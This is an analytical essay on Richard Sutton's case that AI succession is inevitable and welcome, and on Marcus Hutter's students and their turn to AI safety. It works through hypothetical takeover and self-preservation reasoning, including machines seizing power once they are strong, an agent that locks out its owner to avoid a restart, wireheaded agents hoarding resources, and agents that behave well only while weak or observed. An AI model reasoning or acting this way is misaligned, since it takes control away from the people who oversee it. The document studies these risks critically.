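The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, recorded the fullest version of the argument in September 2025. Sutton gave it in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level and will reach superintelligence.
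4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable, and Patel accepted all four steps of his argument. A world run by people with improved memories would fulfil this forecast, and so would a world with no people left. Covering such different outcomes makes the forecast more likely to come true but less informative.

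Sutton called the steps "clear and sure to happen". If each step had a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, the chance of all of them holding would be only about 66%, so the strength of each step matters.

The first step is true today, since no world government exists. But people don't need to agree on how to run the world to agree on one ban. In 1987, governments that disagreed about a great deal signed a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Those chemicals had substitutes, though, and giving up superintelligence would cost far more. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts the value of human-level AI at 15 quadrillion dollars or more, and says that each advance towards it makes stopping harder. Russell opposes succession, so his agreement on this point is good support for Sutton's forecast.

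The second and third steps have no date. BetaKit reports that Sutton had earlier estimated a one in four chance of something like human-level AI by 2030 and a one in two chance by 2040. In Singapore he said superintelligent agents would take several decades. Even if such agents are certain to arrive eventually, people may have time to prepare, and their preparations could affect which kind of succession they get.

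#### Do the most intelligent always end up with the power?

Among people, intelligence and power are only loosely connected. The best mathematicians, for example, rarely run countries. The fourth step looks more plausible if we compare species. A chimpanzee is much stronger than a person, but chimpanzees live only where people leave them room.

Machines could gain power through economic growth alone. Suppose they own 1% of the world's wealth and people own the other 99%, which grows by 3% a year.

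| Yearly growth of the machines' wealth | Years until they own half |
|---|---|
| 4% | About 480 |
| 10% | About 70 |
| 30% | About 20 |

Any lasting advantage in growth is enough, but its size determines whether the change takes a generation or several centuries. Nobody in this example steals anything. A comment on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession* likewise points out that people could gradually lose power without anyone violating their property rights.

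However, the machines have to own what they earn. If the law treats them as tools, their owners get the wealth, however clever the machines are. Sutton's Toronto proposal to treat some AIs as citizens would remove this obstacle, so his forecast depends partly on people following his advice. If they don't, the machines would have to get around the law or persuade people to change it.

Russell has a more ambitious answer to the fourth step. He grants that people can't keep power over more intelligent machines forever if the machines' goals differ from their own. He therefore proposes machines that act in people's interests but are uncertain what those interests are. He calls the mathematical model of this an assistance game.

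Suppose the cleaning robot finds some papers on the floor. It thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner wants them thrown away, in which case throwing them away is worth 1, and a 40% chance that the owner needs them, in which case it is worth −1. Throwing them away at once is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and leaving them is worth 0. Starting towards the bin but letting the owner switch it off is worth 0.6 on average, because the owner will stop the robot only if the papers are needed. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

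The advantage disappears if the robot becomes certain about what its owner wants, and it shrinks if the owner makes mistakes. Russell admits that such machines are still some distance from replacing today's chatbots. But if engineers could build them, the most intelligent things would use their abilities for people, and Sutton's fourth step would no longer be inevitable.

#### The premise that Cohen shares

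Cohen agrees with Sutton that more capable agents tend to gain resources. His reason is that the agents would use the resources to protect their reward. Sutton doesn't explain to Patel why this tendency exists and presents it as obvious.

They differ on whether anyone can prevent it. Cohen's greatest hope was that governments would ban dangerous agents, but the first step of Sutton's argument suggests that governments can't coordinate well enough to do so. If Sutton is right about governments and Cohen is right about the agents, people are in more danger than Cohen estimated. The forecast alone therefore doesn't support Sutton's optimism.

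### From "will happen" to "should be welcomed"

In the abstract of his UCLA talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) writes that we can see AI as a stage the universe was bound to reach, "in which case it should be embraced". But this value judgement doesn't follow from the forecast. Every person will die, but that doesn't mean we should embrace death or close the hospitals.

If nobody can change something, there may be little point in being upset about it. That is at most a reason to calmly accept the part that nobody can change. Sutton told Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes, and people may still be able to influence which they get, even if he is right that some form of succession is coming.

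Sutton argues that succession is good partly because people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so building an intelligent machine would be a great success for science and the humanities. That is a reason to be proud of the research, but it doesn't justify giving the machine power, just as understanding a virus doesn't justify letting it out of the laboratory.

#### Replication and design

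Sutton also thinks the way interesting things come about is changing. He calls plants, animals and people "replicators", which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work, as parents can have a child without knowing how intelligence works. In the coming "age of design", he expects people to understand the minds they build and be able to change them, and those minds to design others. He ranks this age with the origin of stars and of life as one of the universe's great stages.

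Sutton's own research seems unlikely to lead to minds that anyone understands in this way. In "The Bitter Lesson" he advised researchers to build in only the methods of learning and to let machines discover the rest. His Oak agent would invent its own subtasks and concepts. Its designers, much like parents, would know the learning rule but not what a particular agent had learned after ten years. Patel made the related objection that people would be handing power, very fast, to entities they don't fully understand.

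#### The point of view of the universe

Sutton suggests that we judge the change by stepping aside from being human and taking the point of view of the universe. Earlier in the same conversation, however, he criticised language models for having no goal, and said that without one "there's no sense of right or wrong or better or worse". The universe has no goal either, so by his own standard nothing, including succession, is better or worse from its point of view.

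Sutton could reply that he only meant an impartial view, one that counts the interests of machines as well as people. This more reasonable position would give people duties towards machines that can suffer or enjoy their lives, and it supports his objection to slavery. But an impartial judge would count people's interests too, and most people have a strong interest in not being displaced. To conclude that succession is good, the judge would have to know what the machines' lives were like and what happened to the people, and his argument covers neither.

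#### Offspring or strangers

Sutton told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to see AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to see them as something else and be horrified. He found it strange that such a strongly held feeling could be a choice.

Patel replied that kinship does not guarantee good behavior. The Nazis were human, and people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing power to them. What we call the machines does not affect what they do. Sutton answered that most people have little influence anyway, over atom bombs or even their own governments. The title of his interview with Faggella expresses the same idea.

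Most individuals do have little power, but the people who control governments and bombs need air, food and the work of other people. Even a cruel ruler has some reason to keep a population alive, whereas a machine that ran its own factories might not. Losing control to such a machine would be a bigger change than passing it from one group of people to another.

A reader of *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critique of a 2025 book chapter by Sutton and his former student David Silver, raised a further objection to the comparison with children. The reader was happy to entrust the future to the next generation only as long as it couldn't do anything irreversible. Until now, later generations could repair earlier mistakes, but AI might soon make it possible to lock in one set of values permanently. The critique's author replied that an AI with human-like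 social and moral instincts might do as well as our descendants, or better, because programmers could adjust the instincts. That would make the comparison with children much more convincing, but alignment research would first have to find a way to give an AI those instincts.

#### How much people may ask of the future

Sutton also thinks the present world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel compared this to Russia before the revolution, when a person could be right that the tsar governed badly and still want to know what the Bolsheviks planned before supporting them. Sutton agreed that people should be concerned about the future and try to make it good, but he warned against feeling entitled to have things always go our way because we were here first. He advised people to work on their own lives and families, and considered it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole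 future develop in a particular way.

But researchers who build a superintelligent machine hardly limit themselves to local goals. They may affect everyone else's future far more than someone who asks them to wait. The comment on *Alignment and succession* adds that if everyone pursues their own desires, succession follows anyway, because developers want powerful AI, which then pursues its own goals. Sutton's advice is therefore not neutral between possible futures.

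Patel suggested that people could at least raise AIs as they do children, with values such as honesty and a refusal to do harm. Sutton doubted that everyone could agree on a set of values, but he accepted general principles and added one of his own: change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". This principle is the most attractive part of his position, but it's hard to reconcile with the rest. If succession is inevitable, it will also happen to people who never agreed to it. A strict rule of consent would let them veto it, but the first step of Sutton's argument implies that nobody could enforce such a rule.

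### Fear and central control

The other value judgement is political. At Upper Bound, Sutton said that the arguments for controlling AI and for controlling people are "eerily similar", and that fear drives both. His examples were tariffs, economic sanctions and restrictions on speech for people, and letters calling for a pause, attempts to align machines with people's goals, and limits on computing power for AI. He wants "decentralized cooperation" instead, in which people or machines work together for mutual benefit while pursuing different goals. In Singapore he warned that central authorities could abuse their power and become authoritarian.

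This danger is real, since a government that decided who may use advanced AI would have enormous power over everybody else. But it doesn't apply equally to all his examples, because a ban on large computers needs an authority to enforce it and training a robot to respect its owner's wishes does not.

One of Russell's proposals shows that even strict safety rules can be partly decentralised. He wants computers to refuse to run any program that doesn't come with a mathematical proof of its safety. Each computer could check the proof itself, so no central office would need to issue certificates. But Russell also wants developers to have to prove that their systems will not cross "red lines", such as breaking into other computers, and governments would presumably have to enforce those.

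Sutton's remark in Shanghai that some people benefit from fear doesn't show that the fear is mistaken, and people who benefit from AI have a motive to play down its dangers. Sutton himself told Patel that an AI which absorbs knowledge from its copies could take in viruses or "hidden goals" that change or destroy it, and he expects this to become a big concern. If it's sensible for a machine to check what it takes in, it's also sensible for people to check machines' goals before giving them power.

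#### When cooperation pays

Sutton's own remedy is to change the world AIs live in. He argued in Singapore that people who grow up where cooperation isn't rational won't cooperate, and he wants AIs to see cooperation as natural. Openmind, the research institute he co-founded in 2023, will publish all its results freely so that no country can control them. Schmidhuber, by contrast, expected a freely available recipe for AI to produce machines with conflicting goals.

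In Toronto, Agüera y Arcas supported Sutton's hopes for coexistence by saying that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed, and said that he wanted to get away from dominance. The claim is plausible if "exterminating" means a deliberate campaign, but dodos died out after sailors and their animals reached Mauritius, though nobody planned it. The Neanderthals, whom Sutton himself mentioned to Patel as a possible comparison for us, disappeared after modern humans spread into their territory.

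Whether cooperation is rational depends on how strong the two sides are. Suppose a machine would gain 60 by trading with a town over the years. Trying to seize the town's land and power stations would gain it 100 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Trading is better for the machine if its chance of success is below 60%. If it becomes strong enough to succeed nine times in ten, the attempt is worth 90 on average, and self-interest no longer favours trade.

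According to Sutton's fourth step, the most intelligent machines will gain power, so people will be less able to make cooperation worthwhile for them. His plan for many separate minds helps if other machines punish the one that attacks, but they might instead share the town among themselves. In the long run, people would be safe only if the machines valued them or valued cooperation for its own sake. Sutton hopes for this too, but giving machines such values is an alignment problem, and he has listed alignment among the attempts at central control.

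### Does he play down the risk?

Sutton expects machines or augmented humans to take over the leading role, whereas many people who dismiss the danger of AI doubt that machines will ever surpass us. It would therefore be unfair to say that he plays down the risk in his forecast. He also told BetaKit that he feared people would believe whatever language models tell them. TechSpot's *Reinforcement learning pioneers harshly criticize unsafe state of AI* reports that he and Barto compared the way AI companies release their products to building a bridge and testing it on the public.

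The criticism is fair regarding what may happen to people afterwards. An "unalloyed good" has no bad side, yet three months later Sutton told Patel that bad outcomes were possible. In these talks he doesn't explain how likely they are or what would prevent them, and he doesn't separately address the danger that concerns Cohen most, that people might not survive.

Sutton meets the definition of a succession advocate, because he tells people not to resist their successors and encourages them to think positively about the change. His advocacy is milder than the most extreme kind, though. Russell disagrees with people who argue that we should "get rid of human beings altogether", but he doesn't name Sutton as one of them, and Sutton hasn't called for that. Sutton wants coexistence and expects the world to become more exciting for people.

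### His teacher and his student

If this position followed from reinforcement learning, we would expect the field's leading experts to hold it. Andrew Barto supervised Sutton's doctorate and developed the field with him. In Brodsky's interview with him, *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, Barto called alignment "a non-trivial problem". He hoped that reinforcement learning could help machines incorporate their users' values, but said he had no prescription for it. He wanted designers to specify rewards carefully, so that a system doesn't come up with something unexpected and possibly harmful.

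Barto doesn't see the use of aiming for human-level intelligence. He is more interested in robots that help disabled people and in better medical treatment, so he would rather not take Sutton's third step. He also thinks systems with several reward signals are important, since different parts of the brain probably receive different signals. This view is about how to design agents and implies nothing about who should lead the world.

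David Silver is closer to Sutton in his ambitions. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) reported that he had left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. According to WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, the company has raised $1.1 billion to build "superlearners" that learn by trial and error. Silver describes the mission as "making first contact with superintelligence". But he says the work has to benefit humanity, and he has promised to give the money he makes from his shares to charities that save lives.

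Silver plans to train agents in simulations, where researchers can watch how they treat others, including less intelligent agents. This is a sensible test, and safer than first trying the agents in a real city. But it would miss an agent that behaved well only while it was weak or under observation. Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that any simulation is "microscopic" beside the real world, so good behaviour in one may reveal little about behaviour outside it.

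Silver and Sutton disagree with most alignment researchers about how hard the technical problem is. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* says their chapter treats getting powerful agents to follow commands or care about human welfare as a straightforward problem with a solution they can already outline, and strongly disagrees. Both men's optimism may owe something to their experience with agents whose rewards they could repeatedly correct. But Silver is confident that people can direct powerful agents, whereas Sutton believes people should sometimes let the agents choose their own goals.

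Sutton's politics explain the second belief better. Amii, the Alberta institute where he is chief scientific adviser, calls him a libertarian in its profile. This fits his distrust of central authority and his preference for voluntary cooperation, which he applies to machines as well as people. Reinforcement learning can't settle whether he is right to do so, because a reward defines success for one agent but doesn't determine whose success should matter when a machine and a person have different goals.

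## What Hutter and his students went on to do

Sutton's case for succession is one man's opinion, but the claim about Hutter concerns a whole circle, which a few famous names may not represent. Its best-known alignment researchers are Legg, Leike, Everitt, Orseau and Cohen. Only Legg, Leike and Everitt took their doctorates with Hutter, and the list leaves out all of his students who never worked on safety.

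### Six doctoral students

Public records of Hutter's students are patchy. His Mathematics Genealogy Project entry lists only Joel Veness, so anyone who relied on it would conclude that none of his students went into alignment. Theses, biographies and university records together list him as a supervisor of at least six people.

The categories for Hutter's students follow the earlier definition of an alignment researcher, which counts published technical work on alignment and posts devoted to it. A student is "mainly safety" if such work makes up most of their career since the doctorate, "partly safety" if they have done some of it but have mostly worked on other things, and "not safety" if their known work includes none.

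| Student | Doctorate | Main work since | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Lugano, 2008 | Co-founded DeepMind and led its early safety work | Partly safety |
| Joel Veness | New South Wales, 2011 | Atari agents, prediction and compression | Not safety |
| Tor Lattimore | Canberra, 2013 | Bandit theory | Not safety |
| Jan Leike | Canberra, 2016 | Alignment research at three AI companies | Mainly safety |
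| Tom Everitt | Canberra, 2018 | Agents' incentives, at DeepMind | Mainly safety |
| Elliot Catt | Canberra, 2022 | Universal AI and language models | Partly safety |

Legg is a doubtful case because he led safety work at a company whose main purpose was to build AGI. Catt is also a doubtful case. His thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022), has one chapter on safe exploration, but it is based on a paper that Cohen led and to which Catt mainly contributed the experiments.

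An agent is asymptotically optimal if its behaviour eventually becomes as good as possible in every environment it might be in. In the chapter, Catt and his co-authors show that such an agent will eventually be incapacitated. Roughly, it can never stop testing actions that might be better, and some of them are traps. If a cleaning robot had a 1% chance each month of testing something fatal, it would have about a 30% chance of lasting ten years. Their alternative, called Mentee, leaves the exploring to a human mentor and asks for advice less and less often. In a small grid world with traps, Mentee could outperform the asymptotically optimal agents, which often fell into the traps.

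But in the thesis as a whole, Catt argues that universal AI is a "viable and realistic approach" to artificial general intelligence. He expects better approximations of AIXI, guided by theorems, to lead there eventually. Most of his chapters serve that aim.

Lattimore is the clearest example of a Hutter student who did not turn to safety. He went from Canberra to a research post at the University of Alberta, then to Indiana University and DeepMind (*Tor Lattimore*). He wrote the book *Bandit Algorithms* with Alberta's Csaba Szepesvári. Bandit theory studies a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds and has to balance trying new ones against playing the best so far. Lattimore also wrote a paper with Orseau and Hutter on agents that seek knowledge, but that doesn't by itself count as alignment work.

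The six are probably not all of Hutter's doctoral students. ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus*, which lists 87 of his papers, suggests further candidates: Mayank Daswani, Phuong Nguyen, Sultan Javed Majeed, Samuel Yang-Zhao and Matthew Aitchison. Co-authorship doesn't prove that they were his students. If all five were, Daswani would count as working partly on safety because of his work with Everitt on self-modification, while the papers listed for the other four are about learning algorithms and benchmarks. The share of students with any alignment work would then fall from four in six to five in eleven.

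### The same rule for Sutton's students

Five people who took their doctorates with Sutton offer a rough comparison: David Silver, Hamid Maei, Adam White, Rupam Mahmood and Khurram Javed. They are known for game-playing programs, learning algorithms, robots and continual learning, and none is known for technical alignment work. Silver is a possible exception, since his chapter with Sutton outlines a way to keep powerful agents aligned.

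Four of the six people in Hutter's group count as alignment researchers, compared with none of the five in the Alberta group. If chance alone distributed four alignment researchers among these eleven people, all four would end up in Hutter's group about 5% of the time. But this figure depends heavily on single decisions about whom to include and how to classify them. If Silver's work counts as partly safety research, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time. If it doesn't, but Hutter's five further candidates are included, the figure is 11%.

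Even these percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is, because neither group is a random sample. A student who joins a well-known alignment team is easier to find than one who takes a job at a bank. Students also influence one another, so Leike and Everitt, who overlapped in Canberra and then worked together at DeepMind, are hardly independent cases. Graduation dates matter too. Of the three students who finished before 2015, only Legg did any alignment work, while all three who finished later did some. By then the field offered jobs and grants. The count supports the claim that alignment work is common among Hutter's students and rare among Sutton's, but it can't establish how large the difference is.

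### Where they work

Leike has had the most prominent career in alignment. He left DeepMind for OpenAI, where he worked on training language models with human feedback. In July 2023 OpenAI put him and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in charge of a "superalignment" team and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person. This resembles Leike's earlier plan to have AI helpers check the work of stronger AIs, and in both plans errors might accumulate. In May 2024 he resigned, publicly complaining that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic to continue the work.

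Everitt stayed at DeepMind. He has studied incentives with causal diagrams, in which arrows show what influences what. In a diagram of the cleaning robot, one path runs from its actions through the floor to its score, and another runs through the camera alone. From the second path, designers can see before training the robot that it may gain by interfering with the camera.

Orseau, who wrote the papers on the delusion box and safe interruptibility, was never Hutter's student but a co-author from AgroParisTech. Catt's thesis lists him among the people who guided it. His more recent work with Hutter has moved away from safety. ML Anthology lists six papers by the two men since 2020, on subjects such as pruning neural networks and compressing data, and none is about alignment. One of the six won an award in 2023 for a search method that learns to solve a Rubik's cube after examining only a few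 hundred positions.

Cohen, by contrast, has kept to safety research. He wasn't a doctoral student of Hutter's either, and gave Oxford as his affiliation when he and his colleagues presented their sealed-room agent in 2020. He later worked with Stuart Russell at Berkeley. DBLP, a database of computer science papers, lists a 2025 article by Cohen and Hutter called "Imitation learning is probably existentially safe". Its title fits Cohen's view that the danger comes from agents that pursue reward rather than from programs that copy people.

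Daniel Filan wrote papers with Leike, Everitt and Hutter in 2016, then did his doctorate at Berkeley. He reaches other researchers mainly through interviews on his podcast, AXRP (2021), where he asked Alex Turner what "power" means in stories of AI systems that deceive and subjugate people. Turner later became a leading critic of the assumption that trained networks aim at reward. Cole Wyeth, a younger co-author of Hutter's, helped start AIXI Labs, an organisation that puts AIXI at the centre of alignment research.

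### Hutter's own turn

Hutter came to AI safety later than Legg and more slowly than Leike or Everitt. In *Research Projects of Marcus Hutter*, from around 2010, he called optimal decision-making his favourite project. The open problems he listed for it, none of which concerned safety, included in what sense AIXI is optimal, how far ahead it should look and how to scale it down to something a computer can run.

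After that he began to support safety research as well as supervise it. The Future of Life Institute's *The Control Problem for Universal AI* records a $276,000 grant for a project he led while he was still in Canberra. But safety has remained a small part of his output. It is the main subject of about five of his 87 papers listed in ML Anthology, and Cohen is the first author of four of those. The list omits several relevant papers from 2016 and 2017, so the true share is somewhat higher. Hutter seems to have done most of his safety research with people who were already interested in it or became interested while working with him.

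Hutter gave safety more prominence in 2024, with a chapter in his textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, written with David Quarel and Catt. The book, which runs to more than 500 pages, ends by asking whether anyone can build superintelligent agents, whether somebody inevitably will, and what would follow. Hutter's 2012 essay asked similar questions, but the textbook also introduces students of the theory to the problems of controlling such an agent.

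That November he gave his keynote "ASI Safety via AIXI", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Hutter writes in the abstract, included in *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, that very intelligent agents would act to further their goals, "posing a potential hazard" unless those goals are aligned with human ones. He presents AIXI and its variants as a way to study the hazard with mathematical rigour. In 2012 he had declined to say which futures were desirable, but here he treats one of them as a problem to solve.

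Most of the remedies in the talk come from Hutter's work with his students and co-authors: choosing at random among good options, keeping an agent from wanting to change its goals, assuming the worst and asking a mentor, and limiting the agent to short episodes. He also raised the safety of the machines themselves, in case they become conscious and people come to think they matter morally. This is a noticeable change of emphasis from 2012, when he suggested that freezing or killing a backed-up mind might be acceptable.

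#### An agent that wants to stop

The most unusual proposal in the talk is the one Martin, Everitt and Hutter had made in 2016, an agent with only negative rewards that shuts itself down once it is strong enough to do so. A reader of the slides raised three objections in a LessWrong discussion, *Has anyone reviewed Marcus Hutter's ASI Safety via suicide?*

One objection is that a weak and harmless system doesn't stop anybody else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky has pointed out that a sponge is harmless too. The comparison is a little unfair, since Hutter's agent could do useful work before it stopped, but it would stop just when it became capable enough to help against a dangerous rival. The reader also doubted that an agent built around special reward ranges could compete with the best commercial models. A company that wants superhuman work has little reason to buy an agent that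 stops working once it reaches that level.

The remaining objection is more serious. An agent that wants to stop may need power to prevent anyone from restarting it. Suppose the cleaning robot loses 0.4 in every cycle and its owner restarts it whenever it shuts down. If the robot expects to experience the 100 cycles after the restart, it expects to lose 40. If it can make a restart impossible in ten cycles, for example by locking its owner out, it loses only 4, so it prefers to do that before shutting down. The proposal is safe only if the agent can shut itself down without anyone's cooperation and doesn't expect to come back.

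#### Would a wireheaded agent still want power?

According to one listener's account of the talk, Hutter also conjectured that an agent that had taken over its own reward would keep protecting itself and acquiring resources, and he invited doctoral students to prove or disprove this. Twelve years earlier, he had guessed that AIXI would probably leave its reward alone because hacking it would be fatal. His later conjecture is less reassuring and close to Cohen's view.

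The listener preferred the opposite conjecture, that an agent with full control of its reward might simplify itself until only a small, blissful feedback loop remained, needing almost nothing, which would amount to suicide. That could happen if the agent cared only about how good the present moment was. But an agent that adds up reward over time also cares how long the loop keeps running. If something has a 1% chance of destroying the loop each year, the loop lasts 100 years on average. If guards and spare parts reduce the chance to 0.1%, it lasts 1,000. An agent that plans ahead would secure the extra 900 years before simplifying itself, and it would need resources to do so. This makes Hutter's conjecture plausible for agents that count total reward far into the future, though nobody has proved it for all such agents.

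Hutter continued to work on subjects other than safety after the keynote. The abstract of a talk he gave in November 2025, published by AIML (2025), a machine-learning institute in Adelaide, doesn't mention safety, and neither does the abstract of his Sydney lecture. Much of his recent research concerns language models. In "Language Modeling Is Compression", he and his colleagues at DeepMind showed that Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, could compress pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their size, while the standard image format PNG reached only 58.5%. The result supports the school's old idea that good prediction and good compression are the same ability, but it has no direct bearing on what goals such a system would pursue.

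Hutter's part in training new researchers has also shrunk, so any further growth of the school depends largely on others. Since moving to London he can't hire people in Canberra, and he writes in *Available Jobs and Student Projects* that he can co-supervise new doctoral students only in exceptional circumstances.

### AIXI Labs

Wyeth and his colleagues announced AIXI Labs in July 2026. They reinterpret AIXI as short for "AI X-risk Initiative". X-risk is existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable disaster. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund fund the group with grants. The group runs a fellowship, and it was planning a symposium in Oxford and hiring machine-learning researchers.

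Its founders believe that reinforcement learners that keep learning over long periods will come to resemble some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful. They concede that this claim needs a more rigorous argument. They prefer AIXI to textbook reinforcement learning because the textbook theory usually assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. Catt's chapter on traps shows why that assumption matters.

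The group has two immediate aims. It wants to make a scientific case that superintelligence is dangerous, and to make it strong enough to persuade leading researchers and perhaps support a pause. It also wants to turn cautious agents like Cohen's into methods that work on language models. The founders think the second aim will succeed only if aligning AI is fairly easy and superintelligence doesn't arrive too soon, and they say they can't be sure of either.

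An organisation that sets out to strengthen a case may seem to have decided the answer in advance. The founders reply that, under probability theory, they can't honestly expect their own estimate of the risk to rise. If they put it at 30% today and expected their research to raise it to 40%, they should already say 40%. They can, however, expect the research to make existing dangers easier for other scientists to see. This expectation depends on their belief that the dangers exist, and a sceptic would expect the same research to reassure people. The founders' promise to publish results that contradict them is therefore important, but outsiders can judge it only once such results appear.

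#### Could the research make AI more capable?

When the group announced its plans, one reader asked what it would do with a discovery that made AIXI-like agents practical. The reader suggested that a language model could already propose actions and write reward programs for a modern version of MC-AIXI. A member answered that the group doesn't intend to build approximations of AIXI and would argue against training language models to become more like AIXI.

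The group doesn't dismiss the worry, and acknowledges that people who had thought hard about AIXI may have played key roles at the companies building the largest models, and that a start-up called Q Labs wants to create AIXI itself. It argues that engineers usually build a capability before theorists explain it, so the missing part is the explanation. It also argues that only useless research is completely free of this risk. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the benefits of a particular result outweigh the harm.

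The school's record gives both sides some support. Hutter and his colleagues tried to make AIXI more practical. "Self-Predictive Universal AI" (2023) replaces AIXI's exhaustive planning with learned predictions of the agent's own actions, and proves that the resulting agent converges to AIXI. Yet the systems that made DeepMind famous relied mainly on deep learning, not on theorems about AIXI. The circle has contributed to capabilities more visibly through people such as Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, and Veness, who helped create its Atari player. The jobs that AIXI Labs fellows take afterwards may likewise matter more than the proofs the lab publishes.

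## Did the theory create the concern, or did concerned people choose the theory?

Alignment work is common among Hutter's doctoral students and rare among Sutton's, but counting careers can't tell us why. People who already worried about powerful machines may have chosen to study AIXI, or people may have studied it for other reasons and become worried through the work. Conferences, online forums, institutes and employers may also have caused the difference by rewarding anyone who turned results about AIXI into papers on safety.

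These explanations differ on when evidence of concern should appear. If selection is right, a researcher's concern should be on record before they take up the theory. If formation is right, the concern should appear only after they have done some work on AIXI, and ideally be linked to a particular result. If surroundings matter most, safety papers should appear when the grants and jobs do, whatever their authors believed as students. More than one explanation can hold for the same person, since someone who arrives slightly worried may become much more worried among colleagues who rarely talk about anything else.

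### Leike worried first

Jan Leike, who has given the clearest account of his own path, says he became interested in AGI and its safety before he came across AIXI. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he dates that interest to around 2012, when he was a master's student reading widely online and wondering what to do with his career. He was working on software verification, in which researchers prove that a program does what its specification requires. AIXI excited him because it was a model of AGI that he could prove things about. TIME traces his interest in alignment to the works of Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kurzweil had also influenced Shane Legg.

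This is a clear case of selection, though Leike's choice of theory also depended on timing. In 2012 nobody could tell which methods would lead to AGI, so he wanted to work on something general that would not go out of date. DeepMind's Atari player and its Go program AlphaGo later persuaded him that he should study deep reinforcement learning, and he gave up AIXI soon after his doctorate. He remained concerned, which would be odd if the theory had caused his concern.

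Leike told this story seven years after the events, when he was leading DeepMind's alignment team and had a reason to see his career as a direct path to that work. His 2016 doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, is better evidence because he wrote it before he joined the company. In the acknowledgements, he thanks four fellow students for encouraging him to read more of LessWrong and the blog Slate Star Codex. This wording suggests that he had already read some and that the people around him strengthened his interest. The abstract covers only theory and doesn't mention safety.

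Leike published his first safety paper about five years after he became concerned, and he recommends a similar delay to others. In Wiblin and Harris's interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018), he advises students to build research skills first and switch to safety late in the doctorate or afterwards. He thinks many people switch too early. Anyone who follows this advice will publish theory before safety papers, even if they were worried from the beginning. A historian who had only Leike's list of publications would therefore wrongly conclude that the theory created his concern.

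### Orseau and the detuned television

Laurent Orseau seems to have started with the theory rather than the concern. In his 2013 interview with MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he called AIXI a "tour de force" that unifies planning, curiosity, learning and most other parts of thinking. He considered approximating it a very plausible way to build real AGI, and he never gave danger to people as a reason for his work.

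Orseau also described self-delusion as a defect in the agent. He pointed out that the knowledge-seeking agent he had recommended in 2011 had its own defect. It was designed for deterministic worlds, and in a world with randomness it might mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. A cleaning robot with this defect would be useless but would not threaten anyone. Orseau was then finishing a paper with Tor Lattimore and Hutter on an agent that would lose interest in the noise.

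He did expect attacks on the machines. He said that future AGIs would probably face "a gigantic number of cracking and modification attempts", and that they and their designers should be prepared. Three years later he had co-written the paper on safely interruptible agents and told the BBC that it was sane to be concerned about AI. Going by these dates, the theory came before the concern.

Orseau's silence in 2013 is weak evidence, however, because Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed him, did not ask whether AGI might be dangerous. He asked about wireheading, agents that are part of their world, and routes to AGI. By 2016 Orseau had also moved to DeepMind, which was building up a safety team, so his new surroundings are as good an explanation for the change as AIXI is.

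### Everitt, Cohen and Wyeth

*Tom Everitt, MSc*, a Lifeboat Foundation profile from Everitt's student years, gives AI safety as his speciality. It lists his three safety papers of 2016, then one on decision theory and three on search and optimisation, including one on whether the difficulty of an optimisation problem can be measured. If the list runs from newest to oldest, as such lists often do, he turned to safety while in Canberra.

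It is less clear why Everitt turned to safety. One clue is that the paper on agents that rewrite themselves grew out of a workshop in the MIRIx series, and Leike's thesis credits the institute with enabling him to run MIRIx workshops. If this was one of them, then Leike, who had chosen AIXI out of concern, would have helped create the surroundings that led Everitt to take up safety.

Michael Cohen's case is even harder. By 2020 Cohen and colleagues were publishing on an agent in a sealed room, so he was working on safety and AIXI together. When the hosts of Hear This Idea asked him what problem he was stuck on, he said he was trying to make his pessimistic agents run efficiently in practice. His answer is a sign of commitment, but it doesn't show when his concern began or where it came from.

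In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026), Cole Wyeth writes that researchers in universal AI generally take the risk of extinction seriously. He is not sure whether the subject makes them concerned or concerned people are drawn to it, but he guesses that the second is more likely. His guess is useful because he knows many of the people involved. But he offers no dates or cases, and several of these researchers began their careers long before he did.

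Wyeth's recent change of direction fits none of the explanations well. He has been moving from curiosity-driven research to direct work on safety because he now expects superintelligence sooner. One reason is that he had made poor predictions based on his earlier view of what language models couldn't do. News about AI led him to change direction, as the success of AlphaGo had led Leike to move from theory to experiments.

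### The dates side by side

| | First recorded concern | First work on universal AI | First safety paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter | 2003 | 2000 | 2016 |
| Legg | Around 2006, second-hand; 2009, in a talk | Mid-1990s | 2017 |
| Orseau | 2016 | By 2011 | 2016 |
| Leike | 2012, by his own account | By 2015 | 2017 |
| Everitt | Unknown | By 2016 | 2016 |
| Cohen | Unknown | By 2020 | By 2020 |
| Wyeth | Unknown | By 2025 | By 2026 |

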